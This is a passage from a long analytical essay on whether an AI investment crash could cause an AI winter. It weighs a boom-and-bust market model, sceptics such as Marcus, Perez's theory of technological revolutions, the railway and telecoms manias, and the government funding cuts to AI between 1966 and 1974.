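- **Supply** grows as investment pays for new production, at a rate b, and shrinks as existing production falls away, at a rate d.
- **Demand** recovers at a rate r, but more slowly as it approaches the capacity of the market, u₀. It falls as customers get what they want. The term αxy is the demand that supply satisfies, which amounts to sales.
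- **Investment** rises with sales and fades at a rate c.

Cycles arise because investment takes time to become supply. Suppose demand is high and supply is low. The first sales attract investment, and for a while supply, sales and investment grow together. But the investment keeps adding supply after most of the demand has gone. Sales drop, and investors withdraw. Production then shrinks, demand builds up again, and the next boom begins.

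If investment responds weakly to sales, each swing is smaller than the last and the market settles. If it responds strongly enough, the swings never die out. Roman and Bertolotti derive a formula for the value of α at which the swings become permanent.

A simple case, which is not in their paper, shows what the formula means. Let r, c and d all equal 1. In the steady state, the fraction of the market's capacity that remains as unmet demand is

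p = 1/(αbu₀).

A small disturbance dies away only if 2p² + 5p is greater than 1, so p has to be above about 0.186. The steady state is therefore stable as long as

αbu₀ < (5 + √33)/2 ≈ 5.4.

Now let b be 1 and u₀ be 100. If α is 0.04, the product αbu₀ is 4, and the market settles at a demand of 25. If investors become just 50% more responsive, so that α is 0.06, the product is 6, and the market goes through boom and bust indefinitely.

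In the model, α sets both how fast supply satisfies demand and how strongly sales attract investment. Roman and Bertolotti assume that these two rates are equal. If they are set separately, only the investment response affects the threshold. The other factors in the product also affect stability, so a market can become unstable simply by growing.

This helps to explain what happens in the network version, where each technology has its own supply, demand and investment, and is linked to related technologies. Each technology's market capacity is no longer fixed. It grows at a diffusion rate σ when demand for the related technologies is higher than its own, and it never shrinks. With α and σ both at 0.001, the network settled. When Roman and Bertolotti raised σ to 0.005 and left α alone, they got irregular booms and busts. These were chaotic in the mathematical sense, meaning that two runs with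 almost identical starting points soon looked completely different. The booms and busts generally grew larger until demand collapsed to zero.

Roman and Bertolotti compared only the shapes of their models' curves with real data. A version without investment resembles long-run trends in microprocessors and the early progress of language models. The network version resembles the trade in non-fungible tokens (NFTs, digital certificates of ownership), for which they had data on 6.1 million transactions from 2017 to 2021. They say they chose their parameters to illustrate typical behaviour. They did not calibrate their models to AI investment, so the model can't show which side of the threshold AI is on.

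The model also leaves out much of the argument about costs. It has no variable for what an AI system can do or for what the next improvement costs, and nobody in it borrows money or goes bankrupt. Investment in the model responds to present sales, whereas Anthropic's shareholders are paying for future ones. The model does give a reason to doubt that real demand protects a market, because its market crashes even though customers want the product throughout.

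Its policy advice is harder to follow. Roman and Bertolotti recommend slower investment and more diffusion through open standards and shared knowledge, even though faster diffusion made their network unstable. They answer that open standards can also spread the links more evenly, and that networks dominated by a few hubs become unstable sooner. They conclude that a new AI winter is "not inevitable but remains structurally plausible".

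### The sceptics' case against the technology

Martens treats the usefulness of AI as an open question, and in Roman and Bertolotti's model customers always want more. Marcus thinks the technology itself can't deliver the returns. Language models produce plausible falsehoods, usually called hallucinations. In a column for Communications of the ACM, Marcus argued that if nobody can fix this, generative AI probably won't earn a trillion dollars a year or have the impact people expect.

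He adds an economic argument that would apply even to a reliable product. Developers use similar methods and data, so none of them can keep a technical lead for long, and they end up competing on price. Marcus (2026), in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, claims that events have confirmed this, since prices have fallen, competition has increased and profits are still elusive. He cites a report that Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models cost $10 billion to develop, though his source is a social media post. Niles's figures support the claim about a price war, but Niles doesn't share Marcus's conclusion and identifies as a "circumspect bull".

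The technical half of the case has had mixed results. Hoffmann's *‘Not on the Best Path’* records that Marcus, soon after publishing his 2024 book *Taming Silicon Valley*, argued that language models had reached a "point of diminishing returns". This was largely right about the method that dominated at the time, and Martens came to a similar view. But reasoning models then took over, and METR's time horizon grew about twelvefold in the year to February 2026. Diminishing returns from scaling did not mean that progress was nearly over.

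Marcus's complaint about unreliability has held up better, as Hong's tests of leading models on real work suggest. He also points to a Bank of England study of about 10,000 decision-makers, which he says found limited productivity gains so far. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because we would expect small gains today whether the technology is a disappointment or firms are still learning to use it. Research that Martens cites found that the gains from earlier software were delayed in the same way as those from the electrification of factories.

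By November 2026 Marcus was making a more cautious claim about the technology, that the models might be getting better but might not improve "fast enough to justify the trillions being invested". This is a claim about income, so rising test scores can't refute it. It is also much closer to Martens's position than to the idea that language models are a dead end.

Marcus's predictions of when the collapse would come have been poor. In August 2024, he had just written for Wired that the bubble would burst in 2025, but *Why the collapse of the Generative AI bubble may be imminent* (Marcus, 2024) changed the date to "days or weeks from now, not months". In August 2025, he told Fortune (2025) that the industry was already over the edge of a cliff, but capital expenditure was still rising steeply a year later. He admits that high valuations lasted much longer than he expected.

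On 16 November 2026, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Game over, man* that the bubble seemed finally to have popped, and wondered whether Anthropic could still sell its shares that week. He had more market evidence this time. Nvidia's shares fell by 47.5% between 6 October and 20 November, according to a chart in Bomey's *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (2026). But Anthropic's sale went ahead three days after his post and raised $93.5 billion, more than SpaceX's listing had raised, according to Reuters. Investors who had given up on AI would not have invested that much. AI shares had also fallen sharply several times earlier in the year and then recovered quickly, according to Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026).

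The November fall is not good evidence for his view of the technology either. According to NDTV Profit, JM Financial's analysts attribute it to higher borrowing costs, political resistance to data centres and doubts about the quality of the financing. They note that Nvidia's revenue had doubled and that analysts were still raising their profit forecasts. If they are right, AI companies could run short of money while their customers were still buying more. They see the first sign of this funding pressure in OpenAI's November round, which was smaller and at a lower valuation than before, and compare the situation with the telecoms bust of 1999–2001.

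Even in August 2024, when he thought the collapse was days away, Marcus said generative AI wouldn't disappear. He expected investors to stop investing at the same rate, and some companies worth billions to shut down or be broken up and sold.

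## The case for a financial crash that leaves AI research going

When an AI company goes bankrupt, its creditors sell its data centres and most of its engineers find other jobs. Its investors lose their money, but the buildings and the knowledge still exist, and the next owner gets them cheaply. People who hold the third view think this could happen across the whole AI industry. They accept that a crash is likely but don't think it has to become an AI winter.

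*The AI Bubble Question*, by the analyst firm Creative Strategies, assumes that valuations will fall and examines whether a "synchronized funding stop" will also delay the build-out for years.

### Perez's theory

The theory behind this view comes mostly from Carlota Perez's 2002 book *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital*. Perez counts five technological revolutions: the industrial revolution from the 1770s, steam and railways from the 1830s, steel and electricity from the 1870s, oil and mass production from the 1910s, and computing and communications since the 1970s. Each begins with an installation period, in which financiers back many kinds of experiments, build far more infrastructure than anyone yet needs, and bid up prices until the market crashes. In the deployment period that follows, the technology spreads through the rest of the economy, partly using infrastructure the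 speculators paid for.

A crash can help by letting new owners buy infrastructure for much less than it cost to build. Suppose a network cost $10 billion. To give its backers a 10% return, it has to earn $1 billion a year after running costs. If it goes bankrupt and a new owner buys it for $1 billion, the same return takes only $100 million a year. The new owner can then charge much less, and customers can afford uses that were too expensive before.

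Perez has applied her theory to AI. "I have not seen a golden age happening without a crash," she told the columnist John Thornhill in The Irish Times' *Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI* (2025). Ben Thompson used her theory in *The Benefits of Bubbles*, published in his technology newsletter Stratechery in November 2025. He called AI a bubble and expected it to end in a recession and many bankruptcies, but also to bring lasting benefits. The economist William Janeway argued in an August 2025 essay, reposted in englundmacro's *Ai, Britain’s 1846 Railway Mania and Tulips* (2025), that railroads, electrification and the internet all needed enormous investment before anyone had found viable uses for them on a large scale.

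Perez is less optimistic than some of the people who cite her. She thinks a golden age also requires governments to regulate finance and build new institutions, as they did with antitrust agencies and welfare states. She also warned Thornhill that an AI crash could trigger "gigantic instability", because capital markets already favour speculation and global debt is more than three times GDP.

### The British railway mania

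Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at the University of Minnesota who studies technology bubbles, has gathered unusually good figures for the railway boom of the 1840s. In *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010), he describes how private investors were at one point putting more than twice as much into railways as Britain was spending on its armed forces. Railway shares peaked in July 1845, and by October 1849 his share index had fallen 64%, from 167.9 to 60.5. Charlotte Brontë owned shares that were issued at £50, once traded at £120, and were worth £20 at the end of 1849.

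The railways themselves did much better than their shareholders, as Odlyzko's data show.

| Year | Railway investment | Share of GDP | Miles in service | Revenue | Revenue per mile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1845 | £13.1 million | 2.4% | 2,441 | £6.1 million | £2,499 |
| 1847 | £43.9 million | 7.3% | 3,945 | £8.4 million | £2,129 |
| 1850 | £13.1 million | 2.5% | 6,621 | £12.7 million | £1,918 |
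| 1855 | £11.3 million | 1.6% | 8,280 | £20.5 million | £2,476 |
| 1860 | £10.9 million | 1.4% | 10,433 | £26.4 million | £2,530 |

In the five years after the share-price peak, companies opened nearly 4,200 miles of railway line, far more than had existed at the peak. Revenue doubled in that time. Odlyzko said in Tech Brew's *What history tells us about an AI bubble* (2025) that investors wailed, "but traffic kept growing".

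Investors lost so much on lines that so many people used because costs were higher and revenue lower than forecast. Odlyzko finds that lines cost about 50% more to build than planned, that running them took about 50% of revenue instead of 40%, and that revenue was 30 to 40% below forecast. Even the official forecasts put profits at only about 7% of capital. For every £100 of planned construction cost, a 7% profit would require £11.67 of revenue if running costs took 40%. If revenue were 35% lower and running costs took half of it, the profit would be £3.79. With construction costing £150 instead of £100, that is a return of about 2.5%, less than the roughly 3% that British government bonds paid.

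Companies kept building because they had already spent so much that finishing a line for a small return was better than abandoning it. But Parliament authorised only 8 miles of new railway in 1850, down from 4,538 in 1846, and investment fell by 78% between 1847 and 1852.

So the railways had a winter if we judge by funding alone. But trains kept running, and companies finished lines they had already started. The equivalent for AI would be people still using existing models and companies opening half-built data centres. Paying to develop the next, more expensive model is more like asking Parliament for a new line, which hardly anyone was doing in 1850. The railway mania is therefore good evidence that a technology can keep spreading after a crash, but much weaker evidence that its frontier keeps advancing.

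Railway investment settled at around £10 million a year in the 1850s, still about twice its level in 1844, before the mania took off. A crash on that pattern would leave AI funding above its pre-boom level. But steady funding at a lower level would probably do less for AI than it did for the railways, because every mile of new track extends a railway network, while AI spending has had to keep multiplying to sustain progress.

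### The telecoms boom of 1996–2002

The telecoms boom is more recent and more similar to the AI boom. After Congress opened American telecoms markets to more competition in 1996, companies raced to lay fibre-optic cable across the country. They spent more than $100 billion on it, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025), because they expected internet traffic to grow explosively.

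Much of this expectation came from a claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. WorldCom, which owned one of the largest internet networks, promoted the claim, and the US Department of Commerce repeated it in a 1998 report. Traffic had grown about that fast for a while in 1995 and 1996. Odlyzko and his colleague Kerry Coffman, then at AT&T's research laboratories, showed that growth had since slowed to roughly one doubling a year.

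Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows more than twelvefold a year, compared with twofold if it doubles annually. Estimates from around 2001 commonly put the share of American long-distance fibre in use at 5% or less. If 5% of a network is in use, traffic must grow twentyfold to fill it, which takes about 14 months at the faster rate and more than four years at the slower one. A company with heavy debts might survive 14 months, but few could survive four years. Engineers also learned to send many colours of light down one strand of glass at once, which multiplied the capacity of cable already in the ground and further delayed the date when traffic would fill it.

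Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt. WorldCom, which had also committed a huge accounting fraud, followed in July with about $41 billion. It was then the largest bankruptcy in American history. A Singaporean company later bought just over 60% of Global Crossing for $250 million, although its network had cost more than $10 billion to build.

Afterwards, events largely fit Perez's theory. Thompson argues that the bankruptcies made the fibre almost free for its next users, and that cheap online services grew by using it. Creative Strategies claims that fibre that looked wildly excessive in 2001 was fully used by 2010.

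Research fared worse than the cables. Lucent, which owned Bell Labs, and its rival Nortel each lost more than half their staff within a few years, partly by selling divisions. Internet companies flourished, but the firms that had invented much of the optical equipment had less money to invent more. People who say "the technology" survived the crash are usually thinking of the internet companies. AI developers could end up in either position, since they sell services to the public and also do the research those services depend on.

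### How AI compares

In all three booms, companies spent heavily before the revenue existed. When Thompson wrote in November 2025, OpenAI had announced $1.4 trillion of infrastructure deals against $13 billion of reported revenue, a ratio of more than 100 to 1. A year later the ratio was about 15 to 1. The two ratios may not cover the same contracts, so the improvement may not be sevenfold, but OpenAI's revenue has clearly grown a lot.

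Rivalry made the overbuilding worse each time. Telecoms companies laid cables along the same routes as their competitors. Established railways bought or leased other lines at prices that only very high profits could have justified, and borrowed at high rates to do so. The owners of the acquired lines did well, and the lenders almost always did too, at the expense of ordinary shareholders such as Brontë.

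The booms differ in how much they relied on borrowing. British railways raised most of their capital by selling shares, and a company can cut its dividend without going bankrupt. Telecoms companies owed fixed payments and had to default when revenue fell short. The AI boom is a mixture, because the largest cloud companies have big profits from other businesses, while the neoclouds look more like the telecoms company Global Crossing. If a crash mainly hit the neoclouds, the large companies could buy their data centres and carry on, but if it also persuaded the large companies to stop spending, no one with the money to buy the data centres would have a reason to.

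AI spending is also smaller relative to the economy than the largest railway booms, though the gap has narrowed. In *AI and the railway mania*, Roberts compares a peak of 6% of GDP for American railways with 1.2% for AI data centres, but the AI figure is out of date. At their pace in the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta would spend the equivalent of nearly 3% of US GDP in a year, although some of that is abroad or unrelated to AI. According to the asset manager Payden & Rygel, railways made up 71% of the value of the British stock market in 1848, while the seven largest American technology companies make up about a third of the US market.

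American railways also show how a crash can do damage outside the industry. Roberts quotes the historian Richard White, who wrote that the transcontinental railroads left behind bankruptcies, "two depressions" and social upheaval. Liaquat Ahamed, who has written books on the origins of the Great Depression and the crash of 1873, says in *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression* (2026) that the AI spending boom "terrifies" him, despite the technology's prospects. In a depression, AI companies would lose customers as well as investors, and the third view would be much harder to sustain.

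### Idle fibre and busy chips

Many people reject the telecoms comparison because most of the fibre was idle, while AI companies report that they can't build fast enough. Thompson noted in 2025 that all the largest cloud companies claimed to have more demand than supply. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said Amazon was earning money from new capacity as fast as it could install it. By March 2026 Thompson had changed his mind about the bubble. According to TBPN Digest's *Ben Thompson* (2026), he now thought AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own and call a model many times, had created real demand for all that computing power.

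This is a real difference from 2001 and makes a sudden glut less likely, but it gives investors little protection. Victorian trains were in use too, and railway revenue more than doubled between 1845 and 1850, yet shareholders lost most of their money because the lines had cost too much and each mile earned too little. Investors in a busy data centre likewise need customers to pay enough to cover the cost of building it.

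Some of the demand also comes from the boom itself. Payden & Rygel argue that investors today, unlike the Victorians, can observe demand by looking at the computing power used to train and run AI models. But developers often pay for training with money from shareholders and lenders. If that funding stops, the demand it supports disappears at once, and a full data centre could have spare capacity a month later.

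A glut of chips would have some benefits for research. Owners would rent out spare chips cheaply, and a university or small laboratory could run experiments that it can't afford today. How long this lasted would depend on how long the chips remained useful.

### What would be left after the chips had aged

Thompson himself worries most that chips don't last. Fibre from the 1990s was still useful in 2010, but the largest cloud companies write off their AI chips over about five years, and he suspects their useful life is even shorter. If chips soon wear out or become obsolete, a crash leaves much less for the next owner.

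But the chips sit inside buildings with power connections, which are harder to replace than they look. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in 2025 that the company had been short of space and power, not chips, and that its space and power assets last 15 to 20 years. Jassy described power as perhaps the industry's main bottleneck. Thompson adds that new chip factories and power stations would also outlive a crash. He thinks cheap electricity from bankrupt owners could be the most valuable thing left behind.

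Whether this answers the objection depends on how quickly chips improve. Suppose a data centre cost $50 billion, with $30 billion spent on chips and $20 billion on the building, cooling and power. Its owner goes bankrupt, and six years later the chips are worthless. Someone who gets the site for free and buys new chips at the old price saves $20 billion but still has to spend $30 billion. Buyers of bankrupt fibre networks had no comparable expense, because the fibre still worked. But if the same computing power now costs a quarter as much, refilling the site costs only $7.5 billion, while a competitor starting from scratch would pay $27.5 billion, so the free site saves the buyer most of the cost of a new data centre.

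That sum restores only the old amount of computing power. A developer that needs ten times as much for its next model still has to pay for ten times as many of the new chips, and probably for a bigger site. What a crash leaves behind would therefore help a lot with running today's models or doing research at today's scale, but less with building more advanced models.

Knowledge lasts longer than either chips or buildings. Thompson draws on Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber's book *Boom*, which argues that bubbles get many people to work on parts of the same problem at once. During the dot-com boom, most internet companies bought expensive servers from Sun Microsystems, while Google built its systems on ordinary PC hardware and free software. Google's approach spread after the crash. Thompson expects AI methods to spread in the same way, because developers rarely keep an innovation secret for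 long.

He may be too optimistic about this. Researchers can read a published method decades later, but leading AI developers now keep many of their best methods secret. Unpublished methods survive a bankruptcy only if the staff can take them to another employer that is still hiring. After the telecoms crash, a good optical engineer might have found every likely employer cutting jobs at the same time.

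### How much weight the theory can bear

Perez's theory rests on five cases. In an otherwise admiring review of *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital*, Roehner (2003) points out that five observations can't support firm conclusions about a mechanism with more than five adjustable parts. He also notes that most of her evidence is qualitative, and suggests looking for many more cases in single industries, such as nylon or jet airliners.

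The list also has a selection problem. Railways, electricity and the internet are on it because they went on to transform the economy. A boom in something that proved useless could hardly be included, because no technological revolution followed it. The list therefore shows that technologies which transformed the economy tended to have a crash along the way, but we can't use it to estimate how often a crash is followed by a golden age.

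AI's place in the sequence is also unclear. Perez (2024), in *What Is AI's Place in History?*, considers AI part of the computing revolution that began in the 1970s, much as plastics were part of the age of mass production, rather than a new technological revolution. But the computing revolution has already had its crash, and arguably two. Perez (2009), in *Technological roots and structural implications of the double bubble*, treated the dot-com crash and the financial crisis of 2008 as two stages of a single turning point, together equivalent to 1929. Deployment should have followed, but it still hadn't arrived about 45 years into the cycle, when Kleiner, in *Are We on the Verge of a New Golden Age*, remarked to Perez that the cycle was already the longest on record. Perez later gave six reasons for the delay, chiefly China and a global financial system detached from production.

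She may be right about all six. But under her theory, the crashes of 2000 and 2008 can count as the turning point and another crash can still come before the golden age, so the theory puts very few limits on what happens next. It also can't be used to predict when a crash will come. In October 2025 the historian Lee Vinsel told Tech Brew that the AI bubble might already be deflating, but capital expenditure kept rising steeply for at least another year.

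Investors do not always lose when a boom ends in a crash. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) describes Britain's earlier railway mania, in the 1830s, as wildly speculative and equivalent to about $2 trillion of investment in a modern American economy. Share prices collapsed then too. Within a few years, though, the lines that companies had started during the boom were making good money, so selling in the crash had been a mistake, and people concluded that investors had panicked too early.

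That success later did a lot of harm. When railway shares began to fall in 1845, many investors assumed that the 1830s were repeating themselves and that prices would recover once the building was finished. Odlyzko thinks this is largely why they kept their shares for four years, despite many accurate warnings, until the dividends were cut.

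## Why governments cut AI funding between 1966 and 1974

Private investors paid for the railway and telecoms booms. AI in the 1960s had few private backers, so the first funders to lose faith in it were officials at a handful of government agencies. Cost did count against AI, most clearly in machine translation, but when officials objected to cost, they rarely meant the cost of making further progress. Few of their decisions are therefore a precedent for the cost-explosion path, in which funders leave because progress has become too expensive.

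### Machine translation

During the Cold War, American agencies wanted to read Soviet science. In January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that produced clean English from short, specially selected Russian sentences, which gave the agencies reason to think that computers could translate Russian research. The agencies then aimed for technical translations indistinguishable from an American scientist's own writing. Over about a decade, the Department of Defense spent $11.9 million on machine translation and related work, the National Science Foundation (NSF) $6.6 million, and the Central Intelligence Agency $1.3 million.

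These totals come from *Language and Machines* (1966), the report of the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which the National Academy of Sciences formed in 1964 to advise the three agencies. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, thinks American research on machine translation received only $12–13 million, because much of the Air Force's money probably went to computer equipment.

ALPAC compared the translations that agencies were already buying.

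| Method | Cost per 1,000 Russian words | Usual delivery time |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force staff translators | $40 | not given |
| Air Force machine translation, corrected by people | $36 | 109 days |
| Outside contractors | $33 | about 75 days for an average document |
| Joint Publications Research Service | $21.60 | 15 days for 50 pages |

The Joint Publications Research Service was a government office that sent documents to specialists, who translated them at home in their spare time. Corrected machine translation cost two thirds more than this service and took much longer, though it was 10% cheaper than the Air Force's own translators. Hutchins (2014) summarises ALPAC's finding as "twice as expensive", which overstates the difference a little.

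Over 70% of the $36 went to correcting the text and laying out the finished pages, with their figures and equations. Very little went to computing, so a cheaper computer would hardly have helped. The machine's draft didn't reliably save work either. In one of ALPAC's tests, the fastest translator produced 19.5 words a minute working from the Russian but only 9.2 when correcting machine output. One of the slowest sped up from 5.4 words a minute to 10.9 with the machine's draft.

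The psychologist John Carroll asked 18 Harvard students who knew no Russian to rate the clarity of sentences from six translations of the same book on a scale from 1 to 9. The three human translations averaged between 7.4 and 8.3, and the three machine translations between 4.7 and 5.7. A score of 5 meant that a reader could get the general idea only after considerable study.

Unedited machine output was much cheaper, at $7.63 per 1,000 words, but it wasted the reader's time. ALPAC put the two effects into a formula for the money saved on each 1,000 words:

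S = C_H − C_M − W × N × (T_M − T_H).

C_H and C_M are the costs of human and machine translation, W is a reader's hourly pay, N is the number of readers, and T_M and T_H are the hours each needs to read the machine and human versions. With ALPAC's figures this becomes

S = 21.60 − 7.63 − 10 × N × (0.16 − 0.08) = 13.97 − 0.80N.

The machine therefore saves money for up to 17 readers and loses money for more. One agency routinely printed 175 copies, and for that many readers the machine loses about $126 per 1,000 words.

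The formula is stacked against the machine in two ways. It counts every printed copy as a reader, although ALPAC itself complained about translations that nobody read. It also assumes that machine output takes twice as long to read, as Carroll had found, while another test that ALPAC cited found readers only 21% slower. On that figure the break-even point rises to at least 65 readers. (The same test found that readers of unedited physics translations understood 29% less, and the formula leaves this out.)

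ALPAC also objected that nobody needed machine translation. About 500 translators were registered for work with the US Employment Service in Washington, which had no requests for a full-time translator. The committee was puzzled that agencies would spend so much to mechanise "a small and already economically depressed industry".

According to Hutchins, the report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for about twenty years and made interest in the field almost shameful. Troike (1976) also describes the "virtual elimination" of government support in *The Future of MT*, but he considers the reduction timely because the existing programmes had largely exhausted their methods.

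Funding for machine translation had already started to fall before the ALPAC report. Nelson (1967) reported in Science that sponsors had been losing hope and cutting funds for four or five years. Georgetown's project received nothing after 1963. The Air Force's spending fell from $1.5 million in 1959 to $561,000 in 1962, although it jumped again in 1964, the year its translation system became fully operational. The NSF was still making grants of about $1.5 million in 1964, so the report may have made more difference there. Even after the report, projects at Wayne State University and the University of Texas continued into the 1970s.

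ALPAC still wanted the government to support the study of language by computer as a science, without expecting better translations from it. Its chairman, John Pierce, suggested spending $2.5–3 million a year, more than the agencies had spent on machine translation in an average year.

Some users also disagreed with the verdict. At Oak Ridge National Laboratory, 16 to 20 scientists regularly read unedited machine translations, which were no cheaper than human ones but arrived sooner. Georgetown's director, Ross Macdonald, told Nelson that freely usable machine translation was four or five years away, but admitted that exaggerated claims had turned people against the idea.

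This is the early episode in which cost mattered most, specifically the cost of the product. ALPAC complained that customers could already buy something better for less, not that each improvement was more expensive than the last. Victor Yngve, who led the work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), told the committee that if fully automatic translation proved possible, it would become economical because computers were advancing so fast. But he lacked basic knowledge of how to do it, and he couldn't say how long that would take to find.

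### Neural networks

The perceptron, an early neural network, lost support in a less orderly way. Frank Rosenblatt developed it in the late 1950s with money from the US Navy. In 1958 the New York Times reported that the Navy expected it to lead to a machine that could walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence.

A perceptron multiplies each of its inputs x by an adjustable weight w, adds up the results, and answers "yes" if

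w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … > θ,

where θ is a threshold. After each mistake, a learning rule changes the weights slightly. If some set of weights gets every example right, the rule is certain to find one that does.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, both at MIT, investigated what happens when no such weights exist. A small case conveys the idea of their book *Perceptrons* (1969). Suppose there are two inputs, each 0 or 1, and the perceptron should answer "yes" when exactly one of them is 1. The weights then have to satisfy four conditions:

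- 0 ≤ θ, because two zeros should give "no"
- w₁ > θ
- w₂ > θ
- w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ, because two ones should give "no"

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ isn't negative, 2θ is at least as large as θ, so the fourth condition can't hold and no amount of training can find weights that satisfy all the conditions.

The book's main theorems concern larger perceptrons, which first compute features from parts of an image and then weigh those features. A perceptron can tell whether an image has an odd or even number of black points only if at least one feature covers every point. Telling whether a figure is in one piece requires features that cover more and more points as the image grows. A design that works on a small image therefore can't simply be enlarged.

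None of this applies to networks with several layers of adjustable weights, and a two-layer network solves the two-input problem easily. Minsky and Papert offered a hunch that extending their work to such networks would be "sterile". In practice, nobody had a good way to train several layers, and a workable method did not become widely known until the 1980s.

The sociologist Mikel Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved and concluded, in a 1996 article in Social Studies of Science, that the usual story of *Perceptrons* ending neural network research was largely a later simplification. By the mid-1960s, researchers had struggled to train networks with several layers. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford moved into signal processing, and a group at the Stanford Research Institute turned to the rival symbolic approach, in which programs manipulate logical statements. Olazaran argues that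 researchers were already shifting away from networks and that the book helped make the question look scientifically settled. A few researchers, including Stephen Grossberg and Teuvo Kohonen, kept working on networks throughout.

The sums that perceptron research lost were small, and AI as a whole did not lose them. Military money went to symbolic AI instead, much of it to the laboratory that Minsky had helped to found. Researchers who worked on perceptrons still went through something like a winter while the rest of the field grew.

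### Britain and the Lighthill report

British AI depended heavily on one public body, the Science Research Council. Donald Michie's group at Edinburgh, which was building robots, was pressing the council to buy the American computer that most US AI researchers used. Edinburgh's AI researchers were also quarrelling with each other. The council's chairman, Brian Flowers, asked for an outsider's view from James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids.

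Lighthill finished his survey in July 1972 after two months of reading and correspondence. The council published it with four responses, and the volume is now known as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). He sorted AI research into three categories:

- A, for advanced automation, covers machines that replace people in particular tasks, such as reading printed characters.
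- C, for computer-based research on the central nervous system, covers models that help to explain how brains work.
- B stands for both "bridge" and "building robots". It covers machines that imitate human abilities without doing a useful job, in the hope of helping A and C.

Lighthill approved of A and C in principle but thought they had little to do with each other, so the case for AI as a single field rested on B, which he judged a failure. He expected that within 25 years A would become ordinary engineering, C would merge with biology and psychology, and B would disappear. He wrote that no discoveries in the field had produced "the major impact that was then promised".

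His main technical explanation was the combinatorial explosion. Suppose a robot can choose from 10 actions at each step, and its program checks every sequence of actions to find a good plan. There are a million (10⁶) six-step plans and a trillion (10¹²) twelve-step plans. At a million plans a second, the program needs one second to check all the six-step plans and more than 11 days to check all the twelve-step plans. A computer 100 times faster could search only two steps further in the same time.

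A heuristic, or rule of thumb, reduces the number of options. If it correctly rules out seven of the ten actions at every step, only 3¹², or about 531,000, twelve-step plans remain, and searching them takes half a second. But the number of plans still grows exponentially with their length, so searching for a 24-step plan would take more than three days. Lighthill objected that programs succeeded only when people had supplied detailed knowledge of the particular problem, so success with one problem was little evidence of success with the next.

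John McCarthy, who ran Stanford's AI laboratory, replied in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"* that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and had heuristics to deal with it. His larger complaint was that the survey's categories left out what he considered AI's main purpose, which was to study how anything solves problems, whether it is made of neurons or transistors. For example, both people and machines have to look ahead to play chess. If this study is a science in its own right, its value doesn't depend on its usefulness to factories or biologists.

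McCarthy still conceded that many papers said a computer had done something new without explaining how. He also acknowledged that inventors of supposedly general methods had published predictions for specific dates and been wrong. He himself had bet £250 that a chess program would play at a much higher level by 1978, and he lost.

The responses published with the survey were divided. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, defended category B as basic research into intelligence, and Christopher Longuet-Higgins thought AI was most valuable for explaining human thought. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, was closer to Lighthill's view and disliked the label "artificial intelligence". Michie defended robotics and wanted better computers.

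The damage in Britain is hard to quantify, but an overview published with the online edition of the *Lighthill Report* describes a "massive loss of confidence" among British academics and at the council that lasted almost a decade. Research continued at a few universities, but nobody tried to start another major programme until 1982.

The historian Jon Agar has questioned how independent the survey was. In a 2020 article in the British Journal for the History of Science, he shows that the council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer. Agar also traces the criticism of category B to Lighthill's career-long belief that the best research stays close to practical problems. On this reading, Lighthill was bound to judge robots that did no useful work harshly. Haigh goes further in Communications of the ACM and says that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money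 from Michie's laboratory.

Agar's account makes Lighthill's report weaker evidence that disappointing results caused the cuts, because a council that already wanted to spend less at Edinburgh could choose a reviewer who was likely to agree. The account doesn't show that Lighthill was wrong about the technology. Combinatorial explosion was a real problem, and McCarthy agreed that progress had been modest.

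### The United States

The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), part of the Department of Defense, reportedly spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world combined. Most of the money went to MIT and Stanford. ARPA funded people it trusted, without holding formal competitions or requiring specific results.

The Vietnam War ended this arrangement. Many in Congress thought the military had too much influence over universities, and in 1969 Senator Mike Mansfield secured an amendment that barred the department from funding research without a "direct and apparent relationship" to a military function. (Haigh dates the restriction on ARPA to 1973.) Congress softened the wording in 1970, but ARPA kept shifting toward research with military uses. In 1972 it added "Defense" to its name and became DARPA. George Heilmeier, its director from 1975, wanted researchers to state each project's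 goal, its cost and how to tell whether it had succeeded.

The speech-understanding programme was an early attempt to work this way. From 1971 to 1976 the agency spent about $15 million on systems that could understand connected speech. The written target was a vocabulary of 1,000 words, several speakers, and errors in fewer than 10% of sentences. Dennis Klatt, a speech scientist at MIT, compared the results in 1977.

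| System | Developer | Sentences misunderstood | Average number of possible next words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Carnegie Mellon | 5% | 33 |
| Hearsay-II | Carnegie Mellon | 9% | 33 |
| HWIM | Bolt, Beranek and Newman | 56% | 196 |
| SDC | System Development Corporation | 76% | 105 |

Harpy beat the target, with a vocabulary of 1,011 words and five speakers, because its grammar allowed an average of only 33 words at each point in a sentence (last column). This kept the combinatorial explosion under control. HWIM's looser grammar allowed more than 50 million times as many possibilities for a ten-word sentence. Harpy could therefore understand only users who stuck to its narrow set of sentences.

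DARPA let the programme end and did not fund the follow-on that researchers wanted. Harpy had met the programme's target, so a missed target does not easily explain the decision. The target was too easy for an agency that now wanted something the armed forces could use.

### The dispute over the first winter

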